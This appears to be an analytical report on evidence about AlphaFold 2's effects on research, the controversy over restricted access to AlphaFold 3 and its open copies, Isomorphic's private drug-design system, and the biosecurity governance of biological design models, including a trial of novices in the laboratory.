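Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also asked whether researchers did more or different work after they began to use AlphaFold 2. Their data ran from 2018 to early 2025 and covered nearly five million publications, as well as patents, clinical articles and the contents of the Protein Data Bank. They treated the date of a researcher's first citation of AlphaFold 2 as the date of adoption.

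Researchers who adopt a new tool may already differ from those who do not, so the study grouped researchers by location, discipline, and earlier publications and citations, and compared adopters only with non-adopters in the same group. It then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each side changed. For example, if adopters deposited 10 structures a year before adoption and 16 afterwards, while the matched researchers went from 10 to 11, the adopters' output grew by a factor of 1.6 and the others' by 1.1. Dividing 1.6 by 1.1 gives about 1.45, so adoption would be associated with about 45% more structures.

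The actual estimates of the number of structures were about that size. They include only structures that researchers determined by experiment, not AlphaFold's predictions.

| Outcome, compared with similar non-adopters | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | 45% more | 27% more |
| First experimental structures of a protein | 49% more | 44% more |
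| Structures of proteins linked to disease | 137% more | 39% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more | 5.1% more |
| Citations from patents | 23% more | 34% more |
| Citations from clinical articles | No significant change | No significant change |

The adopters' new structures also tended to differ more from known structures. The images of these new structures were less sharp on average, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to work with. Adopters published only slightly more papers, so AlphaFold does not seem to have led to many hasty publications.

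A paper linked to AlphaFold 2 was about twice as likely as an ordinary structural biology paper to be cited by a clinical article, a result that Hassabis and colleagues repeat. But researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold saw no significant increase in clinical citations across all their work. Only 267 clinical articles cited the AlphaFold papers or work based directly on them. The links to patents are more consistent, although other leading methods in the field had similar ones.

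The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind on its *AI in Science* web page and says that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. Selection is a larger concern than the funding, because matching can account for a researcher's publication record but not for a new grant, a talented student or a promising project. Even after matching, the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold had more structures and patents than the others. The choice of adoption date may add to the problem, because a researcher who has just solved a difficult structure may first cite AlphaFold in the paper announcing it. Adoption would then seem to come just before a success that was already under way.

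Ampudia Vicente and Richardson partly answer this by running the same comparison for people who adopted other leading methods in structural biology. They found little or no increase in the number of structures. If successful researchers simply adopted every new method, those adopters should have shown an increase too. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson still say they cannot establish strict causation without an experiment.

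### What happened to the field

Hill and Stein studied structural biology as a whole, whether or not researchers had adopted AlphaFold. They counted about 61,600 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and structures from the virus that causes Covid-19. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, though it should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. Researchers had collected the data for over 60% of the latest structures after the release, so they were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

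Experimenters also did not move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score for the proteins they studied fell by about one point, which is small compared with the scores' typical variation of more than ten points. Hill and Stein suggest two reasons why experiments continued. Scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even where it has become less useful. Experiments can also answer questions that AlphaFold 2 cannot, such as what shape a protein takes when a particular drug binds to it.

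AlphaFold changed how researchers interpret X-ray experiments on proteins. The X-ray pattern does not give the structure directly, so most researchers start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. This works well when the two proteins share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, researchers studying a protein without such a relative often had to use slower methods. They can now start from an AlphaFold prediction.

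Hill and Stein found that the use of templates rose most for proteins with no similar known structure, increasing by 21 percentage points from just under half of X-ray structures. By early 2024, more than half of the researchers who named a template for one of these proteins had used an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

The second part of the study is about research that uses protein structures but does not produce them, such as work on what proteins do or how they cause disease. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 well-documented proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so a prediction added little information about them. For the rest, the prediction was the first detailed picture of the structure. If the predictions were useful, research on these proteins should have grown faster than research on the other 8%.

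Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before 2021. Afterwards, publications on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Andrea Pauli's work on zebrafish fertilisation is one example. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. A prediction led her team to propose that Tmem81, a protein nobody had linked to reproduction, formed a complex with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea.

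This comparison provides better evidence of cause than the study of adopters, because DeepMind released predictions for both groups of proteins and individual scientists did not choose which ones would receive them. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold by 2024, which suggests that AlphaFold, not some other event in 2021, caused the shift. But the 22% increase is relative to work on solved proteins, so it could mean 22% more work on unsolved proteins, 18% less work on solved ones, or something in between. The result is therefore stronger evidence that scientists changed what they studied than that they did more research in total.

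Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. In a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, they saw no significant increase for the unsolved proteins, although the estimates were imprecise. Drug companies do much of this work without publishing it, so the database may miss some of AlphaFold's effect. A structure alone does not establish that a protein matters in a disease. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study, describes establishing this as a bottleneck, because biologists have to do it before companies invest in finding a drug.

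### Why the two studies can both be right

Adopters deposited 45% more structures, but the field's total hardly changed, partly because adopters are a minority. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cited AlphaFold 2. If AlphaFold had raised the output of the groups behind those structures by 45% and left everyone else's unchanged, those groups would have produced 20.5 of every 100 structures deposited, compared with about 14 without it. The field's total without AlphaFold would then have been about 94. By this rough calculation, AlphaFold would have increased the total by only about 7%, which would be hard to see in figures that vary from one quarter to the next.

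The true effect is probably smaller. If some adopters were about to have a productive period anyway, AlphaFold caused only part of the 45%. Adopters may also have taken grants and X-ray machine time that other groups would have used, in which case some of their gain would have reduced those groups' output. Either possibility would produce a high figure for adopters with almost no change in the field's total.

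The kinds of proteins whose structures are solved can also change while the total number of structures stays the same. Sun and colleagues, whose work had not been peer reviewed as of May 2026, found that the share of structures from novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points higher than the earlier trend predicted. The change was largely confined to papers citing AlphaFold and to proteins for which its predictions were confident. This is consistent with the first study's findings on adopters' novel structures and the second study's findings on the new use of templates.

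The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than the headline figures suggest. AlphaFold 2 probably led scientists to study proteins they would otherwise have avoided, and made some hard experiments easier. So far, nobody has shown that it greatly increased the number of experimental structures or sped up drug discovery.

### What a private AlphaFold could have done

The scientists in these studies were overwhelmingly outsiders using code or predictions that DeepMind had released freely, so their results are weak evidence for keeping a narrow system in the laboratory. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that about 63,000 researchers used AlphaFold directly as a method, far more than one company could employ or supervise. Nobody can measure what openness added, because there was no closed AlphaFold 2 to compare with, though DeepMind's later restrictions on AlphaFold 3 come closer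 to providing that comparison.

A private AlphaFold would still have had considerable value. DeepMind could have proved that it worked, since the contest organisers judged the predictions without needing the code. It could have used the system to find drugs, as Isomorphic Labs set out to do in 2021. It could also have given access to vetted partners, which would have been enough for work like that of Matt Higgins's team at Oxford. The team had tried for years to get a clear picture of a protein on the malaria parasite. When DeepMind gave them access to AlphaFold, they got that picture from its prediction and began testing new vaccines aimed at the protein.

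DeepMind could also have published the predictions and kept the program private. This might have preserved much of the benefit that Hill and Stein measured, because researchers can use a structure from the database as a template or a source of ideas without running AlphaFold. It would have been less useful to people studying newly discovered proteins, altered versions of known ones, or groups of proteins that fit together. Outside developers could not have adapted the code to make ColabFold, and other scientists could not have examined how the program produced its predictions.

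Outsiders' freedom to choose their own questions, which Hassabis valued, would have been the hardest thing to replace. DeepMind could have given a malaria laboratory with obvious needs access to AlphaFold, but it is unlikely to have thought of searching for a fertilisation protein in zebrafish.

DeepMind's exclusive control over the capability might not have lasted long even if it had kept AlphaFold 2 to itself. A university group built RoseTTAFold, a less accurate, partial substitute, within months of learning what was possible. Biologists would probably have used and improved that system, so the loss to science would have been smaller than AlphaFold 2's full contribution.

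## AlphaFold 3: restricted access and the copies that followed

DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2's code and predictions, but it restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which it built with Isomorphic Labs and described in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The new model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the class that includes most drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit, and the licence ruled out commercial work.

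### What AlphaFold 3 added, and who could use it

AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of a protein, but not how a drug would fit into a pocket on its surface. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules, such as a protein and a drug candidate, and predicts the structure they form together. The final stage of AlphaFold 2's network moved amino acids around as rigid pieces. Drugs are not generally made of amino acids, so the final stage of AlphaFold 3 places individual atoms. It starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness in steps, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

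GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported in June 2024 that users of the free server could request 10 predictions a day, a limit later raised to 20. They had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not try out a new drug candidate. Isomorphic was meanwhile using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs for its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners.

The server suited a biologist with a question about one or two proteins, but it was of little use for large searches. To find out which of 200 proteins bind to each other, a researcher has to check 19,900 pairs. That would take almost 5.5 years at 10 pairs a day, or 2.7 years at 20.

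### The protest and Nature's defence

Ten researchers objected in a letter to *Nature*'s editors, submitted on 14 May, and more than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of the month. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* that nobody outside the company could properly test the paper's claims, especially the one about new drug-like molecules. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code but never got it. He told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without code, and that the journal then gave him no chance to review the revised version.

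DeepMind had published pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the program that a person can follow but a computer cannot run. Wankowicz and colleagues expected that turning it into working software would take months. Even then, scientists with only limited access to the original would struggle to confirm that their copy behaved the same way. In their letter, Wankowicz and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had received the standing of a peer-reviewed paper for a level of disclosure that suited a company website.

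*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal accepts that authors sometimes cannot share code openly, and works with them on alternatives such as pseudocode. A *Nature* editorial on 22 May added that private companies fund most of the world's research and often do not publish it in journals, so journals should encourage them to submit it for review. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, replied that *Nature* was applying a double standard because it expects academics to provide their code.

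Both sides had a point. The paper described a program that reviewers could not test, which is a serious gap. But it gave outsiders a design to work from, and they would have had much less if DeepMind had published nothing.

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, but before the editorial appeared, DeepMind promised on X to release the model for academic use, including the weights, within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code under a non-commercial licence and began to provide the weights to academics who applied for them, but drug companies were still excluded. This arrangement fell between vetted access and open weights, since DeepMind chose who received the weights but the recipients ran the model on their own computers.

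### Commercial interest or biosecurity

DeepMind has publicly acknowledged a commercial motive for restricting access. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told a *Nature* reporter that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery". Bryce Johnson, a doctoral student who signed the letter, quotes the interview in the Undark article *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*.

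The evidence for a biosecurity motive is much weaker. Skipper mentioned biosecurity as one of the factors *Nature* considers when authors do not share code, but she did not say it was the reason in this case. Johnson looked for a statement from DeepMind giving that reason and found none. Comments by John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, are evidence against it. He told reporters that the company had consulted more than 50 specialists, and that they had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk.

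DeepMind had also cited safety before. In 2023 it published the code for AlphaMissense, a system for studying genetic diseases, but held back parts of the model and said this was to prevent unsafe uses.

The restrictions fit the commercial explanation better. The AlphaFold 3 server was open to hobbyists but not to pharmaceutical chemists at work, which makes little sense as a precaution against weapons. Only the fixed list of molecules could have served both commercial and safety purposes, because it stopped users from testing new drugs and new poisons.

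### The copies, and how long the lead lasted

Within weeks, AlQuraishi's group began rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode, but several other teams finished first. The accuracy claims below come from the teams themselves.

| System | Developer | First release | Commercial use | Reported accuracy against AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | Not allowed | Close |
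| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | September 2024 | Allowed on its website, and later for the weights | 77% against 76% on a standard test of drug positions |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | Allowed, under the MIT licence | Comparable |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Around the end of 2024 | Allowed since 2025, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Comparable or better |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | The OpenFold consortium, which includes AlQuraishi's group | October 2025 | Allowed, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Close, but not yet equal overall |

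How long DeepMind's exclusivity lasted depends on what a user needed. Academics who wanted the original program waited 187 days, from 8 May to 11 November. Companies willing to use a website had a substitute after 124 days, when Chai-1 appeared on 9 September. Companies that wanted to run and alter the model on their own machines had to wait for Boltz-1 in mid-November, a little over six months after the paper. DeepMind and Isomorphic had been using the system privately before the paper, and had previewed it on the web in October 2023. Counting from the preview, their commercial lead was about a year.

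Boltz-1 came out within days of DeepMind's code, too soon for that code to have helped much in building it. Teams reproducing AlphaFold 3 already had the published method, the public archive of protein structures, and the knowledge that the approach worked. Withholding the code and weights therefore gave DeepMind only a short lead over well-equipped teams, while academics without the computing power to train a model had to wait for someone else to train one.

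Boltz-2, a copy that the MIT group released in 2025, can also estimate how strongly a drug candidate binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 could not do. *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, a *Nature* news story from February 2026 carried by *Scientific American*, says that models of this kind had nearly matched AlphaFold 3.

### Isomorphic's private successor

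Isomorphic has kept its later systems private. The current one, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), is a narrow scientific system like AlphaFold, though it combines several models that do different parts of a drug designer's work. In February 2026 the company published a 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, which describes the system's performance but reveals little about how it works.

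Isomorphic Labs tested IsoDDE on Runs N' Poses, a public test that groups proteins and the molecules bound to them by how much they resemble examples in the training data. According to a summary on the company's website, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar group, where AlphaFold 3 does worst. The company also says that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than the best physics-based methods, at a fraction of the time and cost, and that it can find new pockets on a protein from the amino-acid sequence alone.

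On 334 difficult pairings of an antibody with its target, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. These ratios may be less impressive than they sound, because the underlying success rates could be low. Boltz-2 must have succeeded in at most about 5% of cases, since IsoDDE could not have exceeded 100%, and a rate that low is easy to beat many times over. The same figures imply that AlphaFold 3 produced 8.6 times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2. If Isomorphic's test was fair, Boltz-2, the best-known open copy, was still a poor substitute for AlphaFold 3 in work on antibodies, a large and lucrative class of drugs.

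Outsiders can check the AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 scores by running those models on the public test cases, but they cannot run IsoDDE or examine its training data to make sure it contained none of the answers. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the results. AlQuraishi was impressed by the predictions for unfamiliar molecules and called the system an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic could enter a blind contest such as CASP, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2, to settle much of the doubt without revealing its method.

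Rivals may find IsoDDE harder to copy than AlphaFold 3, because this time they have no pseudocode. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature* that the company had no plans to reveal its methods, and attributed the gains to computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo, of the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to pharmaceutical companies' unpublished structures, and that nobody outside knew how much such data had helped. If it helped a lot, academic groups using only public data may be unable to catch up. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, did not think unpublished data was essential, given the progress his team was making with public data.

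Jaderberg made broader claims in an account of the company's first five years published around the start of October 2026. According to 新智元's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese news article, he said that IsoDDE searches a space of 10<sup>60</sup> possible drug molecules in days, and that laboratory experiments had confirmed the quality of its designs. No computer could examine that many molecules one at a time, so the system must propose candidates and improve them in rounds, which is useful but not exhaustive. Drug companies traditionally test libraries of 100,000 to a billion existing compounds. To judge whether IsoDDE does better, outside chemists would need the structures of its molecules and the experimental results, including the failures.

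### No medicine in human trials yet

As of late November 2026, Isomorphic had not tested any of its drugs in people. In a January interview, which Fortune published as *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said the company had about 17 drug programmes, with some cancer drugs in early preclinical testing, the stage before human trials. He hoped they would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year if the testing went well.

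On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune disease but did not announce a trial. A little later, *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a Wall Street Journal column reprinted in the Hindustan Times, quoted the company as saying only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials".

Isomorphic has gone five years without a clinical trial, so all the evidence for its drugs comes from computers and laboratories, and most of it is private. Given how long drugs take to develop, the lack of a trial is not a failure.

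### What the restriction cost, and what it bought

The restrictions most clearly harmed reproducibility. For six months, scientists could not run AlphaFold 3 freely enough to learn where it failed, and AlQuraishi told GEN that this kind of study had been very valuable with AlphaFold 2. Companies had to wait for a copy or pay to build one. At least five teams also spent money and computing time rebuilding a model that already existed, though their work produced Boltz-2's estimates of binding strength and models with freer licences than DeepMind's.

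How much science was lost is harder to estimate. Studies of AlphaFold 2 could compare research before and after a sudden open release, but AlphaFold 3 reached different users at different times, and its copies arrived before most projects that needed it could have finished. The loss from keeping IsoDDE private may be larger because the restriction has no end date. It is also unclear who at Google would build an open equivalent. According to Exame's *Nobel de Química deixa comando do DeepMind em reestruturação do Google* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had broken up the original AlphaFold team, and Jumper has moved to Anthropic.

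In return, Isomorphic has attracted $7.7 billion in private money: a first outside investment of $600 million in spring 2025 (Fortune, 2025), $2.1 billion in May 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and $5 billion in the November round. The company is reportedly worth $50 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal column. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have signed research deals, and MSD agreed in November to combine its own data with IsoDDE for cancer research (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

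The restriction on AlphaFold 3 does not explain all of this. All $7.7 billion arrived after companies could use Chai-1 and Boltz-1, so the investors were not paying for sole use of AlphaFold 3. They may have been paying for IsoDDE, the staff or the drugs in development. The Lilly and Novartis deals are better evidence that secrecy helped, because both companies signed in January 2024, when AlphaFold 3 was still private. Lilly paid $45 million upfront, much less than the later investments.

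A drug company can also make money from a medicine without keeping its design tools secret, because it can patent the medicine. The case for secrecy is that a rival with the same tool might find and patent the molecule first. Hassabis also argues that commercial success pays for free resources such as the AlphaFold database. That is plausible for Google as a whole, but Isomorphic has no approved drug to sell yet.

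Even a much better design tool may not lead to many more medicines while biologists struggle to identify the right proteins to target. According to the Wall Street Journal column, most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets, but the targets are the wrong ones. Vas Narasimhan, Novartis's chief executive, hopes that within a decade AI will raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%, and cut average development time from twelve years to about eight. If 18 Isomorphic drugs reached human trials, one or two would be approved at the present rate, and about two at the rate Narasimhan hopes for. Companies using open models could see the same improvement, so secrecy will have been worth the harm to patients only if it leads to medicines that those companies would have found much later or not at all.

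## Biological design models: scientific tools that could be misused

The specialists DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold 2 thought it was safe to share because anyone trying to cause harm with a predicted structure would still face many practical obstacles. Hassabis's plan to release narrow systems works only if the other narrow systems are similarly safe. That is less clear for models that design new proteins or genomes. Most users of these models want to understand disease or make medicines, but some of the models could also help someone make a toxin or a virus.

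### From prediction to design

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A generative model takes a goal or the beginning of a sequence from the user and outputs a sequence that may never have existed in nature. Some of these models generate proteins, and Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* describes one that works with an organism's complete DNA.

Biological engineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. According to the US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), AI helps most in the early stages, when researchers look for ideas and design something to build. Some models predict a molecule's structure, and others propose new molecules to make. New designs can get past defences that compare sequences with known dangers.

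Whether a model predicts or generates is only a rough guide to its risk. Predictions of which mutations would help a virus evade immunity could be as useful to an attacker as a generated design, and could also help a vaccine maker prepare for the next variant. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, therefore sorts tools by the kind of work they support. It concentrates on tools that help people design, modify or optimise biological material, and largely sets aside those for classification, interpretation and quality control.

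Rules written for chatbots work poorly for biological design models. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, notes that existing AI governance relies heavily on content filters and refusals. A chatbot can refuse a request that states a harmful purpose, but the input to a design model may be a string of letters with no stated purpose. Many design models also need only modest computing power, so governments cannot control them by restricting the sale of advanced chips, as they can with the largest language models.

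### Evo 2 and the data its developers left out

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. It built the model with the chip company Nvidia and scientists from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. Evo 2 learns by predicting the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns from text. The developers trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. It can process up to a million letters at once, which allows it to relate distant parts of a genome.

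Evo 2 can assess existing DNA and write new DNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) reports that the model was over 90% accurate in separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 can also generate sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium. Hani Goodarzi, one of its developers, suggested using it to design a genetic switch that would turn on a gene therapy only in neurons or only in liver cells, to avoid side effects elsewhere.

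When Evo 2 was released, Brian Hie, another of its developers, acknowledged that its genomes probably would not function in living cells yet, according to The Decoder's *Evo 2 an AI model that understands the language of life*. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the developers have since used it to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these infected and killed their hosts. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and doctors have used them to treat bacterial infections. The experiment shows that an AI system can write the complete genome of a working virus, but not that it could design one that spreads between humans, which would be much harder.

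Arc published Evo 2's weights, its training data, and the code for training and running it. This release is at the most open level on Solaiman's scale, and nobody can reverse it. As the main precaution, the developers had left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. They also said they had made sure the model would not give productive answers about those pathogens. Unlike a refusal, which blocks something a model can do, leaving out data is meant to stop the model from learning it at all. The missing data also makes Evo 2 less useful to people developing vaccines and tests for human viruses.

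The closest comparison is ESM3, a protein-generating model from EvolutionaryScale. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the training data for ESM3's open-weights version also left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. This exclusion is narrower than Evo 2's, which covers whole genomes of a broad class of pathogens. Later tests found that excluding data does not reliably keep a capability out of a model once anyone can download its weights.

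| Model | What it produces | What the developer published | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | The shape of a given protein | Code, weights and predicted structures | Viral proteins, from the database of predictions only |
| ESM3, open version | New proteins | Weights | Certain viral and other pathogen sequences, from the training data |
| Evo 2 | New DNA, up to the length of a simple bacterial genome | Weights, code and training data | Pathogens of humans and other complex organisms, from the training data |

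Evo 2 is also hard to classify as narrow or general. It cannot hold a conversation or write a computer program, but it can do many jobs within biology, and Arc's chief technology officer compared it to the core of an operating system on which others could build applications. Anyone drafting a policy of releasing all narrow systems would need to decide whether a model of all DNA counts as narrow.

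### How dangerous the tools are now

In March 2025, the National Academies' committee found that existing biological AI tools could already design toxins, though the harm would probably be local because toxins do not spread from person to person. Tools might predict some features related to a pathogen's virulence (how severe a disease it causes), but scarce data and the complexity of the biology limited them. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset good enough to train one that could.

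The bacteriophages have made the third finding out of date, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. The committee had recommended an "if-then" strategy for this kind of change, in which agencies watch for a particular dataset or capability and reassess the risk when it appears. One example was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to reproduce. It is debatable whether Evo 2 meets that condition, since only some of its designs worked and none infects humans, but it is close enough that the agencies should carry out the assessment.

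The committee's other main reassurance was that a design on a computer harms nobody until somebody makes it. It found that AI tools did not necessarily make designs easier to build and test, although automated laboratories might later. It also warned against needless restrictions on research and recommended more work on infectious agents, because the same tools can speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

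RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 AI biological tools and selected 57 of the most advanced for close study. They scored each for its potential for misuse, its maturity and how easily people could get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools red, for high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source.

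RAND and its partner deliberately chose the most advanced tools, so the 23% rated red is not an estimate for biological AI as a whole. The ratings describe what a tool might contribute to misuse, not whether anybody has misused it. They are still good evidence against treating all narrow systems alike, because about half of even the most advanced tools raised no immediate concern, while several of the red ones can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

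Few developers build in safeguards. Epoch AI's survey of 1,196 biology-related models, nearly all released since September 2024, found safeguards of any kind in 3.2%. Over half of the models with safeguards were large general-purpose language models. Among the other models, 1.4%, or about 17, had safeguards, and about six of those had filtered training data. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, so practice has hardly changed.

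These percentages make the field look more careless than it is, because many of the models have little potential for misuse and need no safeguards. Epoch AI used a language model to search most of the papers. Its staff checked every safeguard the software found but not every paper where it found none, so they may have missed some safeguards. They may also have counted safeguards that don't work, because they didn't test them.

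More recent work has focused on general-purpose models that operate the biological ones. Many specialised tools are hard to use because a person has to know which one suits the problem, prepare the input correctly and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that AI agents, general models that can plan and use software, could do much of this for people without the training. It also thought agents could help experts do things that are now impractical. It cites a June 2026 RAND study in which language-model agents could already manage the first steps of choosing and operating such tools.

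If the Forum is right, assessing a design model on its own underestimates its risk. A tool that only a few hundred specialists could operate in 2024 may be usable by many more people in 2027, even though its weights have not changed. A developer who releases weights openly therefore has to consider the general models that people will use with them later, as well as those available at release.

Some scientists doubt that AI is that capable in biology yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) quotes Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for gene editing, saying in June that she was "not seeing chatbots coming up with a brand-new idea". But help carrying out an existing idea could be enough for someone who intends harm.

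### A trial of novices in the laboratory

The National Academies' reassurance about making a design depends on laboratory work remaining difficult for people with access to AI. Researchers at Active Site, an organisation in Massachusetts, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026: *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They gave some participants access to the internet alone and others access to the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

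The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, without a teacher or written protocol. Their five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study used a type of virus employed in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous one. It mainly measured how many participants completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

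Very few people completed the core sequence. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of those who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 could do it with a language model by the central estimate. The range runs from 15, meaning the models reduced success, to 52. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is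 weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The trial therefore does not establish that the models helped, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with access to the models to finish. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated that at those rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

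There was some evidence that language models helped people make partial progress. People with the models got further on average in every task that the researchers divided into steps, and successfully grew their cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

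The results are an even weaker guide to newer models. Some of the participants' difficulties came from the models' mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials for assembling DNA. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, researchers at RAND and the non-profit SecureBio later examined the transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Better models may make fewer such mistakes. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise in the scores of successive models on tests of biological skill. However, the models in the trial had also done well on written tests, so high scores do not guarantee that a beginner will succeed.

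Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case for frontier models. They also note that participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and did some of the steps in a simplified form. The trial involved only novices and general language models, so it provides no evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a design model, a combination that worries many specialists more.

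The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund this trial of its members' products. That is a reason for caution, but the researchers registered their main question in advance, assessed the results blind, and say the funders had no authority over the design. Repeating the trial with current models and several times as many participants would be much more informative than further argument about this one.

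### Vetted access and control of data

Developers can limit misuse without keeping a tool entirely to themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed a system of managed (or vetted) access. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* lists three parts: ranking tools by risk, offering different levels of access, and checking that users are legitimate. For example, a developer might let anyone download a model that assesses mutations in human genes, but host a model that predicts immune evasion and open it only to approved laboratories. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* emphasises that there are many options between fully open and fully closed.

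Some developers already vet scientific users. DeepMind gives AlphaFold 3's weights only to academics who apply for them, and Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists who use its general models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving trusted users access to powerful biological tools for safe and defensive work before making them more widely available, which would give defenders a head start.

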